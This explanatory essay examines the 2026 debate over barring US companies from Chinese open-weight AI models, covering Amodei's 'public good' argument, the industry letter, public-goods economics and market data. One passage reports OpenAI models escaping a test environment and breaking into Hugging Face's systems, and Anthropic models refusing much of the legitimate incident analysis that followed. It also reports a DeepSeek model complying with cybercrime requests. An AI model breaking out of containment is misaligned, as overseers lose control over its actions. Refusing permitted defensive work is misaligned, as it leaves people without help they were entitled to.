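# Open-weight AI models as a public good, and whether barring American companies from using them addresses real threats

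## Open weights and the argument over banning Chinese models

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are numbers that determine what the model produces in response to an input, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues explain in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Training sets their values, and anyone with a copy of them has the working model. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, keeps the weights and gives customers access only through an interface it controls. Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories, as Ferrari noted in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (2026). Journalists and officials often call open-weight models "open-source", though many specialists reserve that term for the few models whose developers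 also share training data and code.

In July 2026, the release of Kimi K3 by Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, prompted US officials to discuss barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that a ban would do nothing about the threats that worry him most. In this debate, a dangerous capability is one that would materially help someone cause large-scale harm, chiefly through cyberattack or biology. Here, "ordinary model" means an open-weight model without such capabilities.

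Much of the disagreement concerns safeguards against harmful use, which include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its users and closing their accounts. The developer of a closed model can apply all of these on its own servers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's oversight and retrain it to stop refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, lists this among the distinctive problems of open-weight models, along with the fact that developers cannot recall released weights.

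Distillation, the other recurring term, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely do this to make small, cheap versions of large models. It becomes contentious when a company distills a competitor's closed model at scale, through fraudulent accounts or in breach of the competitor's terms.

### Three ways to use an open-weight model

An American company can use a Chinese open-weight model through the developer, through another firm that hosts it, or by running the model itself, and where the company's data goes depends on which option it chooses.

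Customers who use the developer's own app or API (an interface by which one program calls another) send the developer every prompt and document. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that the data is then typically under the Chinese company's control and may be sent to China, where the government or a competitor might gain access to it. Berlin's data protection commissioner found in 2025 that the app of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, unlawfully transferred German users' data to Chinese servers. It is less clear whether American customers' data goes to China when they use Moonshot's service. Moonshot AI's *Data Usage and Sharing* page places user data in mainland China, but its *Kimi Terms of Services* apply only to users inside mainland China and direct everyone else to an international site with its own terms.

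A third-party host puts a model's weights on its own servers and sells access to the model. The customer's data goes to the host, and it leaves the country only if the host's servers are abroad. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that when Moonshot published K3's weights, seven providers were already selling access to the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Under K3's licence, any hosting business with revenue above $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Microsoft said in June 2026 that it was evaluating a version of a DeepSeek model, hosted on its own Azure cloud, as a cheaper option for one of its workplace products.

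Self-hosting means running the downloaded weights on hardware the company owns or rents, so that no data goes to the developer. Ferrari says that models running on the user's own hardware "do not send anything anywhere". Self-hosting K3 is difficult because the model is so large that it needs a server room. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, its files come to 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI computation. Smaller open models, with around 120 billion parameters, fit on a high-end laptop.

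Of the three, only the developer's own service routinely sends data to China. Concern about data reaching Beijing is therefore a reason to restrict that service, but it gives little reason to restrict the weights. Concerns about how the model itself behaves, such as built-in censorship or poor security, still apply when it runs on American servers.

### The events of July 2026

Moonshot AI announced K3 on Thursday 16 July. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company conceded that the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but reported that it beat every other model in its tests. At launch, customers could use K3 only through Moonshot's own apps and API. The company promised the weights by 27 July and released them on that date, as Sharma records in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). The political argument took shape in the eleven days before the release,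 when the public could not yet download the model.

Even before K3 launched, Semafor reported that a senior White House official had not ruled out executive action on open models and China. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* made the possibility of a ban widely known. According to its sources, officials had tried several times in 2025 to restrict Chinese models, by means ranging from a trade blacklist to liability for American companies that host them, but colleagues who feared harm to innovation had blocked each attempt. Some of those colleagues had since left the government, and K3 strengthened the push for restrictions.

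The sources were anonymous, and not all of them expected a ban. One described pressure that was "slower and more durable", working through procurement rules and public campaigns against companies that used Chinese models. So from the start the dispute was about use restrictions in a broad sense, meaning any rule or official pressure that stops or discourages American companies from using certain models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises later New York Times reporting that supports the core of the story. More than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials described a debate among the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries over sanctions and other measures.

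The administration took a more careful line in public that week. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for such conduct. Axios, in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), interpreted this as groundwork for action against particular Chinese companies, not against open-weight models in general. On 23 July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), their governments' AI testing bodies, published a joint evaluation that placed K3's cyber abilities well below those of other leading models.

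The industry's open letter followed on Friday 24 July, and Amodei's reply on Monday 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights.

The administration did not impose a ban. According to the New York Times, it backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive. Its August AI framework left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) that, by mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. But in November, three people told Reuters (carried by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026) that officials were considering requiring companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. The aim was to discourage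 reliance on them without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

### The industry letter

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the letter as first issued, with 25 signatories including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Dell, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the weekend. By 3 August, the same letter on Microsoft's site, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic. As Shepard observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026), the signatories do not mention China or Moonshot. They present the matter as one of American leadership.

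They make four claims for open weights:

- **Access.** Startups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one or paying the price of the best closed models for every task.
- **Competition.** When many organisations can adapt and deploy good models, developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and application firms all face more rivals, and prices fall.
- **Customer control.** A company can keep its own data, adapt the model to its needs, run it where it likes and avoid dependence on a single supplier.
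- **Safety through openness.** Outside researchers can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards, and defenders against cyberattack need models as capable as those the attackers use.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of them after release and modified copies are hard to trace. They reply that closed models also carry risks, since intruders can breach them and outsiders cannot see them fail, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. On distillation, they ask policymakers to pursue unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures without restricting the technique itself.

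The safety claim is the most ambitious of the four, and the letter supports it least. The signatories argue for it mainly by analogy with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security, and they give no measurements for AI models. Amodei accepted most of what they wrote about access, competition and control. He rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely".

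### Amodei's argument

Anthropic published Amodei's reply on its website. He opened by denying that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He did not lay out his case in numbered steps, but it comes down to five premises, the last of which is also the conclusion:

1. Ordinary models are a public good. They cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them, and businesses, developers and researchers get value from them.
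2. The serious threats lie elsewhere. One is that authoritarian governments build models more powerful than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. The other is that people use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act on aims nobody intended.
3. The threat from authoritarian governments does not depend on whether they release their models openly or on whether American businesses use them. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese laboratory trains in secret and hands only to the army and the security ministry.
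4. The threat of misuse comes from bad actors, who "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".
5. A ban on business use therefore addresses neither threat.

Economists use "public good" in a stricter sense than premise 1 does, to mean a good that one person's use does not deplete and that no one can be kept from using. Whatever the right label, premise 1 describes the benefit that a ban would take away, and premises 2 to 4 are the claims that the ban would not improve safety in return. The benefit depends on a model having no dangerous capabilities, and Amodei did not say whether K3 or any other named model meets that condition.

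The conclusion also depends on premise 2 listing every threat, and some in Congress think it does not. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of American companies' use of Chinese models. They wrote that a company that adopts such a model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it". They also feared that businesses would come to depend on cheap Chinese models and find them costly to replace, as American telephone carriers did with Huawei equipment. If the committees are right, use by law-abiding companies is itself a threat, and premises 3 and 4 could both be true without establishing the conclusion.

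Premise 3 is strongest for self-hosting, where the Chinese developer normally receives neither data nor money. It is weaker for the developer's paid service, because foreign customers may help fund the next model. Sharma cites reports that Moonshot's API revenue tripled after K3's release.

Premise 4 also has a gap, because who the bad actors are matters only for misuse, and Amodei names misalignment as well. A model with serious alignment problems could do damage inside a legitimate company that meant no harm.

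Amodei opposed the ban even though he believes open weights may be more dangerous than closed ones, because it is very difficult to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them after release. The signatories, by contrast, opposed restrictions partly because they think openness makes AI safer. Instead of a ban, Amodei asked for controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

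### Who stood to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with free weights. Many of the signatories build their products on open models and save money when good ones are cheap. Michele Catasta of the software company Replit welcomed the "price pressure" from Chinese models in an interview with Forlini for *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). OpenAI's business interests explain its position less well, because it also makes most of its money from closed models and yet it signed. Forlini guesses that it feared having the government decide which models companies may offer.

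Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* recounts that critics accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business after it refused to sign. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, had already written on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. His denial and the newspaper's report may both be accurate, since he openly supports chip controls and action on distillation, which would also hold Chinese rivals back but would not forbid American companies to run Chinese models.

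## Whether an open-weight model is a public good

Amodei called ordinary models a public good because they are useful and cost only the compute needed to run them. Released weights also nearly meet economists' stricter definition. The hardware needed to run them doesn't meet it, and some developers use licences to withhold part of the benefit.

### What economists mean by the term

Paul Samuelson gave the modern definition of a public good in "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954). He described a good for which each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". A year later he restated the idea as two equations, in a passage reproduced in KEI's *Social Goods*. With a private good such as bread, what two people consume adds up to the total (X = X₁ + X₂). With a public good such as national defence, each person consumes the whole of it (X₁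 = X and X₂ = X). Samuelson called these polar cases and expected many real cases to be a blend of the two.

Richard Musgrave added the question of exclusion in 1959. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, economists now usually require both properties. A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use does not diminish what others can use, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can prevent people from using it. Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good:

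| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: food, an hour on an AI accelerator | Club good: a film in a cinema, the weights of a closed model |
| **Non-excludable** | Common resource: fish stocks | Public good: national defence, clean air |

A closed model's weights are as non-rival as an open model's, since every customer uses the same weights. They are a club good because the developer gives access only to those who pay and follow its terms. Releasing the weights changes only whether the developer can exclude people.

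In everyday speech, "public good" often means something that benefits the public or that the government provides, but the economic definition requires neither. A private company can supply a public good, and a university degree is a private good even though society gains from educated people. Amodei's sentence mixes the everyday and economic senses. His point about cost is close to non-rivalry, his point about value belongs to the everyday sense, and he does not mention exclusion. Chinese officials use the phrase even more loosely. Uren notes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that Beijing has promoted AI as a global public good for the benefit of all humankind while considering export limits that would exclude foreigners from some of it.

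### Weights, hardware and licences

K3's weights are non-rival, because anyone can copy the files without leaving less for the next person. But running the model also requires computing, which is rival because each accelerator can handle only so many requests at once. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups during the rush that followed K3's launch, according to the technology blog Interconnected.

The weights can be a public good even though running them requires hardware. The philosopher Angela Kallhoff, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, allows for barriers to entry as long as nobody uses them to enforce a list of permitted beneficiaries. For example, only people with boats can profit from a lighthouse, but it is still a public good. The hardware for K3 is expensive, and analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run the model on their own infrastructure,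 so most will buy access from a host as a private good with a price per use.

A model's excludability depends on whether its weights have been released. Before release, the developer fully controls access. Z.ai, another Chinese company, offered its GLM-5.2 model only to subscribers for three days in June 2026 before publishing the weights. After release, the developer cannot reach the copies on other people's machines. Even Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which argues for restrictions on Chinese models, concedes that a prohibition cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The developer can then exclude people only through the law, by licensing the weights. A licence works much like a fence around a field, which can always be climbed and keeps people out mainly because courts will back the owner.

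Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and resell the work provided that copies carry the copyright notice. The model card, quoted by SemiAnalysis, advertises "no regional limits".

Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for K3, which grants nearly the same permissions but adds two conditions for large businesses. Hosts with revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

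Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally. The naming rule dates from Kimi K2's July 2025 licence, as Willison recounts, but the rule for hosts is new. The $20 million includes all revenue of the host and its affiliates, not only revenue from K3. Interconnected describes the threshold as "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot has sought as much as 30% of K3-related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but the talks had not produced an agreement, according to Reuters reporting summarised in Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*.

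K3 therefore resembles what economists call a partial public good. The economist Mancur Olson's example was a parade, which people in tall buildings along the route can watch for free while others pay for seats in the stands. Similarly, a company with its own servers can use K3 without paying for the model, but a company that relies on a large host has to pay the host, and Moonshot may get part of that payment.

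It is not yet clear that the looser licence makes hosting cheaper. In principle, hosts of an MIT-licensed model should undercut one another until the price approaches the cost of running it. In *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, Willison (2026) found nine hosts the day after the model's release. Almost all charged $4.40 per million output tokens (the short pieces of text providers use to measure usage), the same price Fortune (2026) lists for the model. Most of K3's first hosts likewise charged the developer's own price, $15. Prices from the first day or so cannot show how competition will eventually affect them.

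Interconnected concludes that Moonshot has also made K3 easier to regulate by asking for revenue in its licence. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that American courts might treat a download alone as an exempt transfer of information, which the government could not easily prohibit. A contract between an American host and a Chinese company, by contrast, is an ordinary business transaction.

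### Why a price shuts out some users

The economic case for free weights depends on the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of each additional use. Suppose training a model costs $60 million, once, and each job it then does uses $1 of computing. Users have 30 million jobs for it, of which 10 million are worth $10 each, 10 million are worth $6 each and 10 million are worth $2 each. Every job is worth more than the dollar of computing it uses, so the total benefit is greatest if the model does all 30 million.

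| Price per job | Jobs done | Users' gain | Developer's profit or loss | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30 million | $150 million | −$60 million | $90 million |
| $4 | 20 million | $80 million | $0 | $80 million |
| $6 | 20 million | $40 million | +$40 million | $80 million |

A price of $1 covers only the computing, so the developer never recovers the cost of training. It must charge at least $4 to break even. At that price users don't run the jobs worth $2 to them, although each would use only $1 of computing, and $10 million of benefit is lost. This loss would occur even if the developer sought no profit, because no single price low enough to serve everyone would pay for the training. Raising the price from $4 to $6 excludes no more jobs and only moves money from users to the developer.

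The economist James Buchanan argued in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* that once a pure public good exists, excluding anyone from it is inefficient, because another consumer adds no cost. Free weights make the $1 row possible because users pay for their own computing, or pay a host that competes with other hosts, and the price no longer has to cover the $60 million.

A closed developer can recover some of the lost jobs without giving the model away. If it can tell its customers apart, it can charge $2 for the low-value jobs and more for the rest. Closed developers already sell their models in several tiers. A more serious problem is that the example assumes the model already exists. A developer that expects to lose $60 million may not train the model at all, and then the total gain is zero, which is less than in any row of the table.

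### Who pays for a free model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the free-rider problem with two neighbours who would each value a radio station at 100. Building it costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If one pays alone, that neighbour loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each therefore prefers to wait for the other to pay, and the station may never be built.

Companies nevertheless train large models and give them away. The free-rider problem can be overcome if one party gains more than the whole cost, because it will then pay even though others benefit for free. Nvidia is a plausible candidate, since every good open model adds to demand for its chips, whoever trained it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) mentions that Nvidia also publishes a streamlined version of GLM-5.2.

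Another way to fund a free good is to tie it to something that people have to pay for. British lighthouses often got their money from dues that shipowners paid in port, where it was possible to charge them. Open-weight developers sell hosting, custom versions of their models, and agents that carry out tasks inside a business. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) suggests that people who use Alibaba's open Qwen models may become customers of its cloud business.

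This works badly when a rival can sell the paid part without paying for the free part. A shopping centre that offers free parking has to recover the cost in its shops, while a competitor next door can let its customers use the same car park and charge less. Cloud companies that host a downloaded model are like that competitor, because they earn money from a model they did not pay to train. Moonshot is trying to collect from them through its licence. Alibaba instead offered the most advanced version of Qwen only on its own cloud.

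Companies also give weights away to win users. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, and the response was so poor that it opened the later ones. Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, said in a November 2025 interview that openness was "necessary" for now if people were to use the company's models. Webster adds that attention helps startups attract investment and talent, and that Chinese companies have too few chips to serve every customer while they train the next model. Letting others run the released models eases the shortage. Once a company is well known and has enough chips, the same motives could lead it to keep its weights closed.

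For now, investors appear to carry much of the cost. Fortune reported that Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion, when its annual recurring revenue was just over $200 million. Investors eventually expect a return. Brookings points out that companies have built very profitable businesses on open systems such as Linux and Android, though it grants that the analogy is imperfect. One difference is that programmers can improve Linux a piece at a time, whereas somebody has to pay for a large training run up front.

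The Chinese state has its own reasons to allow free release. According to Webster, open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, improve the country's reputation and undercut American companies' high prices. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". He also called for security and control, and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance these with openness.

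### What happens if the supply stops

If every Chinese developer stopped releasing weights, American companies could keep running the models they already have but would lose future ones. Their copies would fall behind newer closed models, and they would have to do their own repairs and updates. The supply of future models depends on a few companies and on one government that can block new releases.

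In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. The report, which The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relied on anonymous sources, two of whom said the limits might cover only future models. It also described a system that Chinese legal experts had proposed in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only file a form, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would either not be released or be kept inside China.

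The draft rules of 16 October were milder. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would control exports of 23 AI technologies, simplify licensing for open-source exports and exempt technology that is already public. The ministry accepted comments until 15 November but required companies to register certain transfers immediately. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that two developers soon registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. The account also said that companies could not export large models trained on what Beijing classes as "core data". EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights became public at about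 the time the draft appeared.

So the releases continued while Beijing drafted a permit system for them. The draft would not restrict access through apps and APIs. This is awkward for American customers, because Beijing would regulate the weights they can run privately more tightly than the services that receive their data.

Uren predicted in July that the "golden age" of capable open-weight releases was ending because the American and Chinese governments would both act against them. Washington has not imposed a ban, and Beijing's draft falls well short of one. But Uren expected Chinese limits because a government that values control will not be comfortable for long with companies publishing tools that anyone can use for hacking, and that reason still holds. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a clampdown, since the state already watches its internet closely, but thinks cyber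 threats to Chinese interests might.

### When the benefit is a harm

A developer that releases a model's weights can no more stop criminals from using them than it can stop small businesses. Buchanan allowed for such harm when he wrote that people's enjoyment of a public good may be "positive or negative". Economists call the negative case a public bad, and air pollution is the usual example. An open-weight model with dangerous capabilities would also be a public bad, because one attacker's use would not leave less for others and nobody could exclude any of them.

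The harm also spreads differently from the benefit, because a company that distrusts K3 can choose not to download it, but a hospital cannot opt out of being attacked with it. Licences do not protect the hospital, since a ransomware gang will ignore any requirement to get a separate agreement from Moonshot. Any power to exclude users that remains after a release affects only people who obey the law. A ban on use by American companies would have the same limit, because it would take away their benefit and leave the attackers' copies where they are.

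In the earlier example, free release produced a total gain of $90 million, and closed sale at the break-even price produced $80 million. Free release would therefore still come out ahead unless it let attackers do more than $10 million of damage that a closed developer would have prevented. Only marginal risk counts here, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools and models already allow. The invented figures leave out other advantages of open weights, such as privacy and the freedom to modify, which would raise the $10 million threshold. They also leave out catastrophes. Amodei fears that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, and damage on that scale would far exceed any sum in the table.

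His qualifier, "that don't have dangerous capabilities", excludes dangerous models from the claim. The rest is close to true by definition, because a tool is worth having if anyone can use it, one person's use leaves no less for others, and it cannot do large-scale harm. It is harder to find out which models fit that description. On Anthropic's site, Amodei wrote that the risk of open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", and that such testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government's cooperation.

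Tests can measure what a model can do, but the same ability can be a good or a bad depending on who has it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's closed models, which refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. They then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days. An attacker could also want a model that is skilled at reading malicious code.

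A model without dangerous capabilities can still cause harm. When CAISI asked one DeepSeek model to assist with cybercrime, such as taking over webcams or faking a romance for money, the model complied every time, according to Just Security. Crimes of that kind do not necessarily cause large-scale harm, so a model that assists with them could still count as ordinary while helping to harm people who never chose to use it. Whether it is a public good then depends on whether its benefits outweigh that harm, and calling it ordinary does not establish that they do.

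The qualifier therefore makes the answer depend on tests done before release, while the developer can still keep people from using the model. After release, the developer cannot withdraw the weights, even if later research shows that the model is more dangerous than its first testers thought, or someone modifies it to do things it could not do before.

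## What users gain from open weights, and how much

American companies use open-weight models mainly to do routine work cheaply, and most of the open models they choose are Chinese. The savings are real, but the best-known estimate relies on generous assumptions. A ban on Chinese models would remove only the benefits that American and European models could not replace, and those shrank in the autumn of 2026.

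### Open models' share of the market

Estimates of open models' market share run from 4% to 69% because they count different things. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts open models at 19% of businesses' usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of their spending. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Its main data come from a September survey of 400 American decision-makers responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Menlo's average prices are $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, so 19 of every 100 tokens make up only about 4% of the bill.

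Chinese models accounted for 89% of the spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone for 61%. Companies can use open weights without paying the developer, so this money doesn't necessarily go to China. Some news outlets assumed that it does. *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (财联社, 2026), for example, reports in its headline that nearly 90% of the spending flows to Chinese companies. Open models also account for only 4% of what businesses spend on models, so the Chinese share of the total is about 3.6%.

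The shares on the marketplace OpenRouter are much higher. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* put open models at 69.1% of the tokens there in a 2026 snapshot. Chinese models handled about 58% of American companies' tokens on the site in July, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and can switch models between requests, so they are unusually likely to pick a cheap one. The site is also small. It processed 210 trillion tokens worldwide in the first full week of November, a rate of about 900 trillion a month, while Menlo puts businesses' use of open models alone at 2,900 trillion a month.

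Downloads are a weaker guide to use, because one download may serve millions of customers or none, and automated systems often fetch the same files repeatedly. The House committees' November report put Chinese models at 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

### The claim that 80% of start-ups use Chinese models

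This figure comes from Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave it to The Economist in 2025. He was talking about start-ups that sought funding from the firm and already used open models. VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley’s Lunch* (2025) applied it to all start-ups that pitch to the firm, and Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* applied it to AI start-ups in general.

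Casado's estimate covers only start-ups that use open models, so the share of all start-ups using Chinese models would be much smaller. If a quarter of all the start-ups that approached the firm used open models, his estimate would mean that a fifth of the total used Chinese ones. The estimate was one investor's impression, not a count. It is plausible as a share of start-ups using open models, since Menlo later found a similar proportion in businesses' spending on open models. Claims that apply the estimate to a wider group have no such support.

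### What companies use the models for

The fullest accounts come from three companies that answered questions from the House committees. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant that has about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash both said they had not paid any Chinese developer.

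DoorDash reported that it had non-trivially deployed 25 Chinese model families, defining non-trivial as at least $5,000 in computing and running costs. That threshold is low for a company of its size, so the count gives little indication of how much DoorDash depends on these models.

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports Anysphere's claim that Composer 2 performs about as well as top OpenAI and Anthropic models at a fraction of the cost. The public learned that the base model was Chinese only after an independent developer identified it.

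Other companies have described switching from closed models. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) describes Lindy, a 25-person start-up whose monthly AI bill had grown larger than its payroll. In June 2026 it changed its default model from Claude to DeepSeek-V4. Lindy says this cut the cost of running models by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower responses. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for its engineers and moved routine work, such as code review and document summaries, off the leading American models. Its AI spending fell by nearly half while its token use kept growing.

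These are the companies' own accounts, and a company whose switch went badly has less reason to publicise it. Still, the pattern fits broader data from *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. It found that open models handle high volumes of lower-value work, while closed models handle the more valuable tasks.

### Prices at similar quality

Menlo's average prices exaggerate what a company would save on a particular job, because open and closed models tend to do different jobs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, using list prices and scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. On 1 September 2026, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Claude Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. Mozilla campaigns for open technology,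 but it did not produce the scores.

Other comparisons show bigger savings. GLM-5.2 came within a percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one test of AI agents at about a fifth of the cost, according to 许 in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), the technology specialist Alvin Graylin gave a higher estimate, saying that customers would otherwise pay "10 to 20 times more" for a difference of 1 or 2%. Mozilla's prices do not support his estimate for the best models, where the ratio is closer to two or three.

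A gap of two or three points can also hide large differences on particular tasks. In professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. When Mozilla compared how well models find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. A law firm searching case files would notice this difference, but a company summarising support calls would not. K3, however, took first place in a website-building contest in which developers voted without knowing which model had built each site.

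The cost of a job depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, and some models use several times as many as others for the same job. Prices can also rise. DeepSeek more than doubled its charge for output in August 2026, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in an open model's list price. Customers who disliked the new price could still move to another host.

### Estimates of the total saving

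*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that few studies put a value on open models' contribution to the economy. The best-known estimate comes from the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, whose findings Nagle summarises in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. They used OpenRouter's records of usage, prices and performance to find closed models that people were paying for even though a cheaper open model did at least as well on benchmarks. They then calculated what those customers would have paid for the open model, and scaled the result up to the whole market.

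Nagle and Yue found that open models achieve about 90% of closed models' performance when they come out and cost 87% less to run, according to MIT Sloan. Moving customers to the better-value open models would cut average spending by more than 70% and save about $25 billion a year.

That calculation assumes that:

- benchmarks measure everything customers care about, including reliability and support;
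- customers on OpenRouter resemble the rest of the market;
- switching costs nothing;
- closed developers would not respond by cutting their own prices.

Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, brand loyalty and lack of information keep customers from moving to open models. It is less clear whether customers who keep paying for closed models are making a mistake or know something the benchmarks miss. Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers points to real costs. Developers most often named infrastructure (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%) as obstacles to using open models, while only 17% complained of poor performance. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. A company that counts its engineers' time may therefore save much less than the difference in list prices.

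The $25 billion is also money that customers could have saved in 2025 but did not, whereas a ban would cost them what they save now. Menlo's figures give a rough upper limit on those current savings. If all 2,900 trillion open-model tokens a month had cost $0.70 per million instead of $0.13, businesses would have paid about $20 billion more a year. The true saving must be smaller, because some of those jobs would not be worth running at five times the price, and cheap closed models could do others. Much of the saving is also only a transfer from closed developers to users.

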